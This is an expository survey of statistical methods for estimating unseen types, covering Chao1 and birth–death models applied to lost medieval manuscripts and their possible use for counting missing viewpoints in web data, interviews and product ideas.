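Proot and Egghe acknowledge in *An almost innumerable number of theatre plays*, their account for book historians, that programmes did not survive at random. Owners often bound programmes together, and a library fire in Dunkirk in 1929 destroyed a whole binder. The estimate also covers only plays that had printed programmes. Proot and Egghe put the total number of plays at nearly 15,000, based on the number of schools, their years of operation and their usual output. Most of these plays probably never had a printed programme, which makes them structural zeros.

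Under this model, Chao1's supposed minimum can also be too high when works had few copies. Chao1 assumes that taking an item leaves the population unchanged, but a manuscript can turn up only once. If every work had *a* copies, Chao1 would on average give *a*/(*a* − 1) times the true number of missing works. The error is negligible when *a* is 150, but the estimate is twice the true number when *a* is 2.

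Reworking Chao's proof for documents that each survive independently with probability s gives a minimum of about f1²/(2 × f2 + f1 × s/(1 − s)) missing works. For Dutch, with s at 7.5%, this lowers the minimum from 77 missing works to 68 and raises the maximum share of works that survive from 49% to 52%. The correction is small compared with the uncertainty already in the table.

### Other estimators and old library catalogues

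Kestemont and colleagues also ran three other estimators on the medieval counts. One was iChao1, a refinement of Chao1 that takes into account works with three and four documents. The share of works surviving came out as:

| Language | Chao1 | iChao1 | Jackknife | Egghe–Proot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 38.6% | 36.7% | 33.8% | 31.8% |
| Dutch | 49.2% | 43.7% | 42.4% | 44.0% |
| French | 53.5% | 50.5% | 43.4% | 37.4% |
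| Icelandic | 77.3% | 73.1% | 72.7% | 72.1% |
| German | 79.0% | 75.0% | 70.7% | 65.3% |
| Irish | 81.0% | 81.0% | 73.2% | 79.1% |

None of the alternatives gives a higher survival rate than Chao1, and all of them put Dutch, English and French well below the other three. They disagree most over French. The Egghe–Proot formula assumes that every work began with the same number of copies, so it applies a loss rate inferred from the rarest works to the popular ones as well. That assumption is sensible for print runs, but French scribes copied some romances far more often than others. Agreement among these estimators is weak evidence, since they all rely on the same few counts of rare works.

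Medieval library catalogues provide a more independent check. Historians can see whether each book listed in a catalogue still exists. For the Holy Roman Empire, this method gives a survival rate of about 7% for ordinary manuscripts and about 20% for expensive ones. The team's estimate of 9.0% for all six languages is close to the lower figure, and it should be somewhat high because it is an upper bound. The estimate for German, the most obvious counterpart to the Empire, is 14.5%, which is a less close match. The catalogues are also biased, because few survive, they come from well-protected collections, and their compilers often left out cheap books.

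Historians can use the catalogues to check only the estimate for documents. For works, they have little beyond scattered mentions of stories that nobody can now find, and many missing stories will have left no mention. The 68.3% estimate for works, which is the one that corresponds to missing viewpoints, therefore has no comparable check.

### Why an even literature loses fewer works

Two literatures can lose the same share of their manuscripts but very different shares of their works. For example, two literatures might each have ten works and a hundred manuscripts. The first has ten copies of every work, while the second has 91 copies of one work and one copy of each of the other nine. If each manuscript has a 10% chance of surviving, the first literature should keep between six and seven works and the second about two.

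The literatures differed in evenness, a term from ecology that here describes how equally copies are spread across works. Kestemont and colleagues' main measure takes a Hill number, subtracts one, and divides by the estimated number of works minus one. It runs from 0, when one work has nearly all the copies, to 1, when all works have equally many. By this measure, Irish and Icelandic were much more even than the other four literatures, and French was highly uneven. The team suggests that evenness helped the two island literatures keep their works, and compares this with the even mix of species found on islands. In their simulation, which they did not try to fit to medieval societies, communities whose members copy from only a few neighbours produced a more even culture.

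The arithmetic of evenness is sound, but it is harder to establish that evenness affected how many works survived. The measure divides by the estimated number of original works, so a literature with many presumed losses tends to look uneven for that reason alone. The comparison also covers only six literatures. Scientific American's *How Much Medieval Literature Has Been Lost?* notes that most German works survived even though German is not an island literature. It also quotes Carrie Manore, a mathematical modeller outside the team, who thinks the comparison with islands needs more work.

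### What the counts leave out

Medieval storytellers also passed on tales by word of mouth. The estimate of 1,170 works does not include tales that nobody wrote down.

The team's definitions also excluded saints' lives, chronicles, animal fables and short pieces, along with printed copies and manuscripts made after a cut-off date for each language. The Irish cut-off is 1600, which excludes eight medieval or early modern tales known only from later copies, including the story of Diarmaid and Gráinne. If scribes wrote these tales down before 1600, they belong among the 44 or so missing Irish works in the Chao1 estimate, even though they survive today.

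The apparent loss in English also depends partly on whether language or country defines the population. After the Norman Conquest, writers in England produced romances in a local form of French, often for the same audiences that later read them in English. Adding these Anglo-Norman works to the English ones raises the survival estimate from 38.6% to 51.6%.

### Objections from manuscript scholars

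Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025), in *On the Transmission of Texts*, object that the method treats manuscripts of very different dates as equivalent, although people were copying some and destroying others for centuries. When they simulated this process and applied Chao1 to the surviving manuscripts, it overestimated the survival of works by a factor of two.

That result is consistent with an upper bound, but it shows how loose the bound can be. The factor of two may not apply to real manuscripts because, as Camps and colleagues note, the simulation produced fewer very widely copied works than existed historically. Their own estimate for French, 40 to 50% of works, is only a little below the 53.5% from Chao1.

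Kestemont and colleagues anticipate part of this objection in their supplement. Chao1 does not require every item to have the same chance of entering the sample, so it allows for older manuscripts, which had more time to be destroyed, just as it allows for animals that are hard to spot. This supports using Chao1 as a lower bound but does not make the bound any tighter.

Some historians doubt the value of such numbers. Drimmer, in *That's Numberwang! On Quant Methods and Medieval Manuscripts*, criticises a different study, which used estimated loss rates to estimate how many manuscripts women had copied. Drimmer calls loss rates "a notoriously uncertain conjecture" and asks what historical question the resulting total helps to answer. This criticism applies less to the medieval fiction study, because its most useful findings are comparisons. It found that Irish and Icelandic stories survived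 better than French ones, which few scholars had suspected, and this result holds under all four estimators.

### Why manuscripts suit the method

The team rarely had to decide what counted as one work, because specialists had already listed the works in each literature and the manuscripts that contain them. Specialists usually agree that two copies represent the same work even when the wording differs. French was harder because its tales often belong to long cycles, and the two main databases sometimes disagreed about where one work ended and another began. The team generally counted the larger parts of a cycle as separate works. Such choices can change the numbers of singletons and doubletons, and therefore the estimate.

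The population was also closed. Nobody is still producing medieval manuscripts, so the number of works could not grow while scholars were counting them.

Kestemont and colleagues also report that copies of one work very rarely cluster in one library, so a single fire would seldom have destroyed most of them. Works in the same manuscript could still survive or be lost together. *The Tale of Gamelyn*, an English romance probably not by Chaucer, survives in a striking number of copies because scribes included it in the *Canterbury Tales*.

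## Do models of copying and loss give the same answer?

Unseen species estimators use the manuscripts that survive today to estimate how many works have been lost. Historians can also model what happens to a work's manuscripts after its author finishes it, as scribes copy some and fire, damp and neglect destroy others. They look for rates of copying and loss that would leave roughly the manuscripts found in today's libraries, then see how many works disappear at those rates.

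Modeling copying and loss gives roughly the same survival rate as Chao1 for French tales of knights, but less than a third of Chao1's rate for early Christian prose from Spain and Portugal.

### The birth–death process

The usual model is a birth–death process. Scribes copy each surviving manuscript at a rate of λ per year, and each manuscript disappears at a rate of μ per year. Every work begins as one manuscript and becomes permanently extinct when none are left, since scribes then have nothing to copy.

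Let P be the chance that a work is extinct after t years. At any moment, the original may disappear (at rate μ), and the work is then extinct. Or it may gain a copy (at rate λ), and there are then two manuscripts whose lines of descent must both die out, which has a chance of P². Putting these together gives:

dP/dt = μ − (λ + μ)P + λP² = (μ − λP)(1 − P)

Since P is zero at the start, the solution is:

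P(t) = μ(1 − e^(−(λ−μ)t)) / (λ − μe^(−(λ−μ)t))

For example, suppose that λ is 3.2% a year and μ is 1.4%, which are rates that a study of French manuscripts arrived at:

| Years since the work was written | Chance that it is extinct |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11% |
| 25 | 22% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 250 | 43% |

Half of the extinctions happen in the first 25 years, when most works have only a few copies and one or two accidents can destroy them all. Works that survive this period are fairly safe. After 250 years there are on average 90 manuscripts per work, counting extinct works as zero. If copying went on forever, the chance of extinction would level off at μ/λ, or 44%.

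A work can survive indefinitely only if copying outpaces loss. If the copying rate λ equalled the loss rate of 1.4% a year, the average number of manuscripts per work would stay at one, but 78% of works would be extinct after 250 years and all of them would be eventually.

After printing arrived, scribes mostly stopped copying but manuscripts kept disappearing. To add this phase, let p be the chance that a work is already extinct when copying stops, and let q = 1 − e^(−μT) be the chance that a given manuscript disappears in the T years afterwards. Among the works that are left when copying stops, each extra manuscript is less common by a constant factor, h = λp/μ. So if 100 works have one manuscript, 100 × h have two, and so on. The chance that a work is extinct at the end is then:

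p + (1 − p) × q(1 − h)/(1 − hq)

With T = 250 and the same rates, 97% of the remaining manuscripts disappear. But this only raises the share of extinct works from 43% to 53%, because most of the works that lasted until then had many copies.

### Weitzman and Cisne

Michael Weitzman pioneered simulations of this kind in the 1980s. According to *Why Do Older Books Survive (Sometimes)?* by Godreau, Moins and colleagues, he modelled the Greek and Latin classics from 450 BC to AD 1950 and varied the rates of copying and loss over time, based on historical knowledge and the dates of surviving manuscripts.

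The palaeontologist John Cisne made the approach better known with *How Science Survived* (2005), which borrowed the logistic equation from population biology. In this equation, growth slows as a population nears the largest size its environment can support. For a book, that limit is the number of libraries and people who want a copy. According to *Manuscripts as Fossils* in Science News, Cisne tested the equation on four scientific works by Bede, an eighth-century English monk, and estimated that a popular medieval text had less than a 7% chance of going extinct. Of Bede's 35 known books, 32 survive in some form. This is a lenient test because Bede is one of the most thoroughly catalogued medieval authors and the model was meant for popular texts.

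The historian Florence Eliza Glaze objected that Cisne's model assumed manuscripts were lost at a constant rate, but real destruction came in bursts. Many manuscripts burned when Henry VIII dissolved the English monasteries, and French revolutionaries used parchment for rifle cartridges. Cisne agreed, and had chosen the scientific works partly because nobody had a political or religious reason to destroy them. The model failed on Bede's *Ecclesiastical History*, which was mostly kept in monasteries. Declercq was harsher, writing in *Comment on "How Science Survived"* that the model "seriously underestimates the losses".

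### French tales of knights

Camps and Randon-Furling (2022), in *Lost Manuscripts and Extinct Texts*, kept a limit like Cisne's, set at 100,000 copies of any one work. Their later model with Godreau, the source of the rates above, has no limit. They released it as a preprint in 2025 and published a revised version in *PNAS Nexus* in July 2026.

The model simulates 500 years. Scribes copy manuscripts for the first 250, roughly from the rise of French fiction to the arrival of printing. Copying then stops, and manuscripts only disappear for the next 250. The data cover about 2,000 manuscripts of tales composed before about 1340 and include 117 stemmata, which are family trees of manuscripts that scholars infer from shared mistakes.

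For the published version, Camps and colleagues ran the simulation with many different pairs of rates and trained a neural network to predict what the surviving manuscripts of a work would look like at any given pair. They then looked for the rates that best explained the real ones. The features they matched were:

- the number of surviving manuscripts
- the number of years between the oldest and the newest
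- the depth of the family tree
- the number of points where the tree splits into two, three or four branches
- the number of survivors that are direct copies of other survivors

They did this for three scenarios. In the first, the rates stay constant while copying lasts. In the second, works are most popular when new, and the copy rate falls steadily to zero. In the third, a disaster destroys half of all manuscripts midway through the copying period.

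| | Constant rates | Fading popularity | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy rate, λ (per year) | 3.2% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Loss rate, μ (per year) | 1.4% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Works surviving | 42% | 66% | 48% |
| Manuscripts surviving | 1.4% | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| Works surviving, according to Chao1 | 87% | 90% | 89% |

(The formulas above give 47% of works for constant rates, not 42%. Rounding could explain this, since changing either rate in the next decimal place moves the answer by a few points.)

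The preprint modeled only the constant-rate scenario and estimated that up to 60% of works and 99% of manuscripts were lost. The published version keeps the estimate for works but changes the one for manuscripts to more than 95%. The 60% is the worst case, and if popularity faded, only 34% of works were lost, because early copies helped more of them survive the risky first decades.

The estimate for manuscripts depends heavily on the team's initial assumptions. The team searched for loss rates between 1% and 10% a year because earlier estimates put the total loss above 90%. But even at 1% a year, 92% of manuscripts disappear in 250 years without copying, so a loss of around 90% or more was almost guaranteed.

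The inferred loss rates, between 59% and 75% of manuscripts per century, are also high compared with the evidence from old library catalogues. The preprint cites work by the historian Eltjo Buringh, whose estimates average about 25% a century and reach 43% for the fifteenth century after allowing for libraries that vanished completely. Camps and colleagues reply that catalogues mostly describe Latin religious books in church libraries, and that these books were safer than popular fiction in French. This is plausible, but it's a large gap for the type of book to explain.

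### Why the French estimates agree

Most of the simulated survival rates fall within the Chao1 limits for the real French counts, which are 53.5% of works and 5.4% of manuscripts. Only the fading-popularity scenario falls outside the limit for works.

However, the last row of the table, which comes from applying Chao1 to the simulated manuscripts, suggests that this agreement is partly a coincidence. If the simulations were accurate, Chao1 should have given a similar figure for the real manuscripts, but it gave a far lower one.

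The worked example shows why Chao1 does so badly on simulated data. Out of 100 works, about 43 die out while scribes are still copying, another 10 die out afterwards, and 47 survive. By the same formulas, about 8 of the 47 survive in one manuscript (singletons) and 7 in two (doubletons), so Chao1 estimates that about 5 works are missing. That is a reasonable minimum for the 10 that died out after copying stopped. But the other 43 had no manuscripts left by then, so they are structural zeros and had no effect on the number of singletons and doubletons.

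This limit also applies outside medieval literature. An unseen species estimator applied to a collection that built up over time can at best estimate what the collection missed from the population that existed when sampling began. It gives little idea of what had already vanished by then.

### Early Christian texts from Spain and Portugal

In *Transmission and Survival of Iberian Patristic Texts (3rd–5th Centuries)*, Guidi, Moins and Camps applied both methods to the writings of early Christian authors from the Iberian Peninsula. They found 67 texts in 1,159 manuscripts. Six are poetry, and two poets, Prudentius and Juvencus, account for more than 300 of the 365 poetry manuscripts. The main analysis therefore covers only the 61 prose texts, which survive in 794 manuscripts.

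The birth–death model needed changes because these texts had a much longer history. The revised model has three phases. Authors write new texts from 201 to 500, scribes keep copying them until 1450, and from then until 1700 manuscripts disappear and no new ones are made. A third rate, Λ, sets how often new texts appear in the first phase.

| Method | Original prose texts | 95% interval | Share surviving |
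|---|---|---|---|
| Jackknife | 89 | 70–108 | 69% |
| Chao1 | 93 | 64–173 | 66% |
| iChao1 | 99 | 70–178 | 62% |
| Birth–death model | 313 | 220–338 | 19% |

The estimates for manuscripts are even further apart. The unseen species method puts survival at no more than 10%, and the birth–death model puts it at about 0.5%. The model's median estimate is that about 160,000 manuscripts once existed, but its 95% interval runs from 37,000 to over two million.

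Guidi and colleagues note that the two methods don't strictly contradict each other, because the unseen species figures are minimums and an estimate of at least 89 texts is compatible with one of 313. They suspect that the gap is related to the time span, since the French tales circulated for about 400 years before printing and the Iberian texts for more than 1,000. They also find the unseen species result odd because it implies that the Iberian texts survived better than the French ones, despite the fall of the Western Roman Empire and several invasions. Scribes and librarians may have taken more care of religious texts, but Guidi and colleagues doubt that this is enough to explain the difference, and they don't choose between the methods.

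Both figures are questionable. Over such a long period, many texts could have disappeared while scribes were still copying others, and Chao1 would not count them. So the true survival rate may be well below 66%.

The birth–death estimate has a different problem, because constant growth compounds. At the French rates, 950 years of copying would turn one manuscript into an average of about 27 million. To produce only 794 survivors, the model needs a copy rate barely above the loss rate. That puts μ/λ close to one, so most texts die out. The low survival rate therefore depends heavily on the assumption that scribes copied at the same rate in the sixth century as in the fifteenth, which Guidi and colleagues call very unlikely. If most of the copying happened in a few busy periods, more texts could have survived. The interval of 220 to 338 texts doesn't include this uncertainty, because it was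 calculated assuming the model is correct.

### What the simple model gets wrong

Godreau and colleagues list three ways in which a birth–death process with constant rates fails to match real manuscripts.

The constant-rate model produces too few works that barely survived, as well as too few that were widely copied. At the rates for French, it predicts that about 17% of surviving works have just one manuscript, compared with 41% in the real counts, which include fragments. The average number of manuscripts per surviving work is much closer, at 5.8 in the model and 6.6 in the counts. The shortage of single-manuscript works matters for estimating loss because the rarest works are the ones most like those that disappeared.

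The model also predicts the wrong dates for surviving manuscripts. It assumes that the number of manuscripts grows exponentially, and old ones have had longer to disappear, so nearly all survivors should be recent. Godreau and colleagues calculate that a manuscript from 1450 would be 15 times more likely to survive than one from 1300. But a great many French manuscripts survive from around 1300. The model could explain them only if scribes had copied most manuscripts several times a year, which is far more often than historians think possible.

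Real family trees of manuscripts are more lopsided than simulated ones, with most of the surviving copies on one branch. This might mean that some lines of manuscripts were kept in safer places or were in greater demand.

They propose solving this by letting the rates vary over time and including two kinds of manuscript. Plain working copies are copied often and wear out quickly, while expensive library copies are rarely copied and last a long time. Each new copy has a fixed chance of being a library copy. Many old manuscripts can then survive, because the library copies preserve a record of what was circulating when they were made.

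So far, Godreau and colleagues have only tried an extreme version of the model, in which library copies never disappear and every surviving manuscript is a library copy. In this version, French production rises in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries and falls in the crisis of the fourteenth, as historians would expect. But they acknowledge that this version comes close to assuming that the surviving manuscripts reflect what people produced. They haven't yet used the model to make a new estimate of how many works were lost.

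### Copying and loss on the web

Camps and Randon-Furling suggest that content spreads on the web in a similar way. To apply the model to viewpoints, we could treat each page that expresses a viewpoint as a manuscript. The copy rate, λ, would be how often a page leads someone to repost it, quote it or repeat its argument on another page, and the loss rate, μ, would be how often pages disappear.

The loss rate is the easier one to measure. For *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), the Pew Research Center sampled nearly a million pages that Common Crawl had saved between 2013 and 2023, and checked in October 2023 whether they were still online. Of the pages from 2013, 38% were gone. If pages disappeared at a constant rate, that would be about 4.8% a year, more than three times the rate for French manuscripts in the constant-rate scenario. But 8% of the pages from 2023 were also gone, and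 a constant rate would have removed less than 5% even in a full year. So the rate isn't constant. Many pages seem to disappear soon after they go up while others last for a long time, a bit like the two kinds of manuscript.

A pretraining corpus, though, only loses a page that disappears before a crawler reaches it. Pew found its pages through Common Crawl, which had already saved them. If a crawler reaches a page at an average rate of c per year, the chance that the page disappears first is μ/(μ + c). With μ at 4.8%, this is about 5% for a page that a crawler would reach once a year on average, and 49% for one reached once in twenty years. Pew's sample can't show how often this happens, because pages that disappeared before Common Crawl found them were never in it. They are like the 43 works that died out before copying stopped.

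The copy rate λ is harder to measure, because a count of duplicates includes repeated crawls of the same page and doesn't show how quickly people made the real copies. Measuring it would require keeping the duplicates, with their dates and URLs, and tracing which came from which. Since few exact copies survive deduplication, reposting helps a viewpoint get into a corpus mainly by giving the crawler more chances to find it.

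No published study seems to have measured how any of these rates differ between viewpoints. The closest evidence may be Pew's data on Twitter, where nearly one in five tweets were no longer publicly visible within a few months, compared with more than 40% of tweets in Turkish or Arabic. This data compares languages and includes tweets from accounts that became private or were suspended, so it is weak evidence about particular opinions. But it shows that loss rates can vary a lot between groups of people.

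Even small differences in loss rates could matter. Suppose two viewpoints each start on one page and people copy both at 6% a year, but pages with the first disappear at 3% a year and pages with the second at 5%. In the long run, the first has a 50% chance of dying out and the second 83%.

These figures assume that a viewpoint can only spread by copying, which is true of a medieval romance but not of an opinion. If every page saying that nobody should sell the first catch of the season disappeared, a fisherman who believed it could simply write another. The model therefore needs a further rate, ν, for how often people express the viewpoint without copying it from an existing page. If μ is greater than λ, a standard result for this kind of process gives the long-run chance that no page expresses the viewpoint at a given moment:

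(1 − λ/μ)^(ν/λ)

Suppose μ is 4.8% and λ is 2%. If someone writes the viewpoint down afresh once every twenty years on average, there is a 26% chance it is missing from the web at any given time. If someone does so once every five years, the chance is about 0.5%. So whether a rare viewpoint is online may depend mostly on how many people hold it and how often they write about it, and we can't learn either from page counts alone.

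## What counts as one viewpoint, and has anyone estimated how many are unseen?

Unseen species estimators and copying models both depend on knowing when two items belong to the same type. Corbet could ask a taxonomist whether two butterflies were the same species, and scholars of medieval fiction mostly agree about which manuscripts contain the same tale. Nobody keeps a standard list of viewpoints. If one person writes that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer, and another that it is wrong because farms pollute rivers, a researcher could count one viewpoint or two.

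Estimates depend heavily on what counts as one viewpoint. In one study of product ideas, changing what counted as one idea raised the estimated total from 103 to more than 2,000. That study is among the closest to estimating missing viewpoints in training data, because researchers have so far applied these estimators to interview answers and inventions, not to the opinions in that data.

### Ways of dividing perspectives

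Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Perspectives*, reviewed 227 papers from language technology and neighbouring fields and found 15 concepts that researchers use to describe the perspective of a text. One of their examples is a forum post about a proposed federal ban on guns. Its writer doubts that a ban would keep guns from criminals and predicts that it would only kill innocent people. Researchers could classify the post in several ways:

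| Way of dividing | What the post would count as | How many categories there are |
|---|---|---|
| Stance (for or against something) | Against a gun ban | Usually three, including neutral |
| Moral value | Avoiding harm | Five pairs in a widely used theory of moral foundations |
| Frame (the side of an issue that a text emphasises) | Crime and security | 15 in a widely used set of news articles |
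| Argument (reasons plus a conclusion) | Criminals will get round a ban, so only innocent people will suffer | No fixed number |
| Social position | The writer's country, gender, party and so on | Depends on what anyone recorded |

The three researchers each scored the 15 concepts from 1 to 5 on four properties, one of which was how many categories people normally sort texts into. All three gave stances the lowest possible score on this and arguments the highest. They disagreed widely about values. Together, the scores mostly fitted a single scale from general concepts, such as ideology, to specific ones, such as individual claims. Because there were only three raters, who also wrote the paper, the scores are better evidence of how the field uses its terms than of how opinions are organised.

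The number of unseen viewpoints depends on whether we count stances or arguments. A modest sample will contain people who are for, against and undecided, so there are almost no unseen stances to discover. The list of arguments may never end, because someone can always add a new reason.

Daffara and colleagues leave the writer's social position out of the scale because it may not match what the person wrote. A corpus could have a million pages by people from fishing villages and none that mention selling the first catch of the season. Counting authors by country or religion therefore doesn't count viewpoints, though it is useful for other purposes.

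### How the categories change the estimate

Suppose someone collects 40 statements about whether it is wrong to eat meat and sorts them by argument:

| Argument | Statements | Argument | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm animals suffer | 8 | People need the nutrients | 4 |
| Livestock heat the climate | 5 | People have always eaten meat | 3 |
| Killing an animal is wrong even if it feels no pain | 3 | Animals eat each other | 2 |
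| Meat is bad for people's health | 3 | Scripture permits it | 2 |
| Ranching destroys forests | 2 | Each person should decide | 2 |
| Manure pollutes rivers | 1 | Herding families depend on it | 1 |
| Crops grown for feed could feed people | 1 | Grazing keeps some grassland healthy | 1 |
| Slaughterhouse work harms the workers | 1 | Refusing a host's food is rude | 1 |

Of the 16 arguments, six appear once and four appear twice, so the Chao1 lower bound on the number of unseen arguments is (39/40) × 6²/(2 × 4) ≈ 4.4.

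A second person might sort the same statements by the value they appeal to. The arguments about climate, forests, rivers and grassland would all go under the environment, the ones about nutrients and disease under health, and so on, which leaves eight values. A third might think that the original categories were too broad. The eight statements about suffering could be three about caged hens, two about pigs in crates, and one each about transport, slaughter and fish. The five about the climate could be three about methane, one about fertiliser and one about refrigeration. The results would be:

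| Categories | Types seen | f1 | f2 | Minimum unseen (Chao1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower arguments | 22 | 11 | 5 | 11.8 |
| Arguments | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4.4 |
| Values | 8 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Stances | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The 40 statements are the same in every row. None of the answers is wrong, but each answers a different question.

Broader categories usually, but not always, lower the estimate. If the sorter moved the two statements about forests into the climate category and changed nothing else, there would be one fewer doubleton and the estimated minimum would rise from 4.4 to 5.9. So a person can't correct for loose or strict sorting by simply adjusting the estimate in one direction.

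### How well people agree

Different people will sort the same statements differently. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) measured how hard it is to count the opinions in a text. They took 762 opinions on 100 topics from Kialo, a moderated debate site where users list points for and against a claim. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rewrite each opinion five times in the style of Reddit comments. Then they joined several rewrites into a paragraph and asked people and language models how many distinct opinions it contained.

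People counted the opinions in a paragraph correctly 44.0% of the time and were off by about one on average. The best of twelve models was right 36.2% of the time. All twelve date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may well do better. The models mostly erred by counting one opinion as several. On the 47 paragraphs that every model got wrong, 71.5% of the answers were too high, apparently because the models mistook a change of wording or an added detail for a new opinion. If a model did the sorting for an unseen species estimate, mistakes like these would create false singletons, which would inflate a Chao1 estimate because Chao1 squares the number of singletons.

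The right answers in this test came from Kialo, which draws debatable boundaries between opinions. It lists "Trophy hunting helps conservation efforts" and "Trophy hunting benefits local communities" as separate opinions. One of the rewrites said that hunting fees pay for conservation and also go back into local communities, which fits both. The score of 44% may therefore reflect overlap between the categories as well as how carefully people read.

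### Measuring similarity instead

One way to avoid hard categories is to let two positions be partly the same. In 2012 the mathematicians Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold extended Hill numbers, the "effective" numbers of types, to do this. Every pair of types gets a similarity between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). The diversity of order q is then:

(Σ p × s^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

Here p is a given type's share of the items, and s is the sum of all types' shares, each multiplied by its type's similarity to the given type. If different types have nothing in common, s equals p and the formula gives the ordinary Hill number.

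At q = 0 the formula is the sum of p/s. Suppose a sample has three equally common arguments, about the climate, forests and animal suffering. The two environmental arguments have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0 to the third. Each environmental argument then counts as 1/1.8, or 0.56, and the argument about animals counts as 1. The total is 2.1 effective arguments, which is between the 2 from merging the environmental arguments and the 3 from counting them separately.

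Researchers still have to supply the similarities, and for large collections they usually take them from an embedding, in which a language model turns each text into a list of numbers that gives its position in a space. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), for example, places product ideas in a space of 512 dimensions and treats two ideas as similar if their cosine similarity is high, which means that they lie in nearly the same direction. This is riskier for opinions, because an embedding may place opposite views close together. For example, "The government should ban guns" and "The government should not ban guns" have the same subject and share almost every word.

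The formula also can't estimate unseen types. A position that nobody in the sample expressed has a share of zero, so it drops out of the sum, and nobody can say how similar it is to the others. The formula can show which kinds of absence would matter, but not whether a sample has them. Suppose a sample misses an argument that one person in a thousand would make. If it is 80% similar to an argument that half of all people make, finding it would add almost nothing to the total at q = 0. If it is unlike all the others, finding it would add about one argument to the total.

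### Unseen themes in interviews

Social scientists face a version of Corbet's question whenever they ask open-ended questions. They usually try to keep interviewing until saturation, the point where new interviews produce few or no new themes.

In 2017, Viet-Thi Tran and colleagues used a model from ecology to estimate the total number of themes in the answers to a large survey. According to Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018), in *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, Tran's team found that once the sample exceeded 50 people, each further person would add less than one new theme. The team assumed that themes occur independently. Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, point out that survey answers are more constrained than ordinary conversation, so the result may not carry over to free-flowing text.

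The estimators also need random samples. *Point of data saturation was assessed using resampling methods in a survey* reports that 85% of 100 published surveys with open-ended questions used convenience samples, made up of whoever was easy to reach.

In the broadest test, Weller and colleagues gathered 28 sets of interviews, 1,147 interviews in all, in which people had listed everything they could think of in some category, such as fruits, swear words or the qualities of a good team. They defined saturation as the point where one more person would add less than one new item. The median set needed 75 people to reach saturation, and only five of the 28 included enough people.

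They also estimated how many items each list would eventually contain, using two methods. One fits a curve to the number of new items that each further person adds. The other is capture–recapture, which uses the overlap between people's lists. If one person names 15 illnesses, another names 31, and five are on both lists, the simplest version estimates (15 × 31)/5 = 93 illnesses in total. Weller and colleagues used versions that allow some items to come to mind more easily than others:

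| What people listed | People | Items named | Total from the curve | Total from capture–recapture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruits | 33 | 62 | 53 | 73 |
| Fabrics | 63 | 143 | 210 | 753 |
| Scary things | 99 | 453 | 662 | 1,213 |
| Qualities of a good team leader | 36 | 151 | 261 | 1,165 |
| Qualities of a good team | 36 | 136 | 297 | 1,615 |

For fruits, the curve's estimate of the total is lower than the number people had already named. For the qualities of a good team, the two methods' estimates differ by more than a factor of five. Some of the capture–recapture figures, including those for fruits and fabrics, are Chao's lower bounds. The figures for teams and leaders instead assume a gamma distribution, which gave much larger estimates and standard errors.

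The questions about teams and leaders come closest to asking about values. Almost everyone who listed fruits named apples (97%), but the most common quality of a good team leader, being a good listener, was named by only 33%. If moral opinions are like this, a sample will contain many singletons, and estimates of what it missed will be high and unreliable. The categories are also less clear. Another set of answers about good teams lists "communication" and "open-communication" as separate items, each named by 39% of people.

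A sample can also look complete because each person gave only a few answers. When Weller and colleagues kept no more than three answers from each person, the median number of people needed to reach saturation fell from 75 to 16, even though this removed many items from the data. Much writing on the web resembles these shortened lists, since people who post about a moral question tend to give only one or two reasons.

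Weller and colleagues conclude that interviewers should focus less on finding every item and more on finding the ones that many people mention. Ten interviews were usually enough to find nearly all the items that at least a fifth of people would name. That is sensible advice for studying what a culture has in common, but not for finding rare viewpoints.

Guest and colleagues also measure how quickly new themes are appearing, as coverage does, rather than estimate how many are missing. They divide the number of new themes in the latest two or three interviews by the number found in the first four to six, and suggest stopping when the result is 5% or less. This ratio can fall to zero while many rare themes remain unseen.

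### Unseen ideas for products

Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, asked how many different ideas an unlimited number of people could come up with. They used 1,368 ideas that students on five courses had submitted for coursework. One set had 290 ideas for products to sell to college students for under $50.

Their main formula assumes that there are T possible ideas, all equally likely. Among N submitted ideas, the expected number of different ones is then:

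u = T × (1 − e^(−N/T))

Given N and u, a computer can solve for T. Finding u was harder, because comparing every pair of ideas would have taken a full working year. Instead, 230 raters each read a list of about 80 ideas, grouped the similar ones, and then marked any that were essentially identical. Kornish and Ulrich counted two ideas as one if at least 70% of the raters who saw both marked them identical. By this rule, the 290 ideas included 271 different ones, and the estimated total was 2,115.

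They also counted ideas at broader levels, by the need that a product met (carrying small items while travelling, say) and by general category (such as travel). They calculated but did not convert a looser rule for identical ideas, which required only 50% of raters to agree. Putting that count through the same formula gives a total of about 1,010:

| What counts as the same | Types found | Estimated total | Share found |
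|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, according to 70% of raters | 271 | 2,115 | 13% |
| Identical, according to 50% of raters | 252 | 1,010 | 25% |
| Meets the same need | 147 | 225 | 65% |
| Belongs to the same category | 88 | 103 | 85% |

So the students had found either an eighth of the possibilities or most of them. The estimates for needs and categories allow some types to be more common than others, and the same adjustment raises the estimate of 2,115 to 2,334. The 95% interval around 2,115 runs from 1,333 to 3,333, which excludes the result of the 50% rule. Such intervals account for chance in which ideas turned up, but not for the choice of what counts as one idea.

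The choice of formula matters here as well. Chao1 doesn't assume that all ideas are equally likely. It gives a total of about 2,290 under the 70% rule and 1,980 under the 50% rule for the groups of linked ideas that Kornish and Ulrich report, a much smaller drop. The looser 50% rule cut singletons from 247 to 197 and pairs from 15 to 11, and these changes partly cancel out in Chao1's formula.

Sorting ideas also raised a problem that rarely occurs with species. Raters could judge that A is the same as B and B the same as C, but not that A is the same as C. Under the 50% rule, a chain of pairs judged identical ran from a backpack with an umbrella to a hands-free coffee sleeve. Kornish and Ulrich therefore merged ideas only if every pair in the group matched. Opinions could easily form similar chains, in which each position differs only slightly from the one before but the positions at the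 two ends openly conflict.

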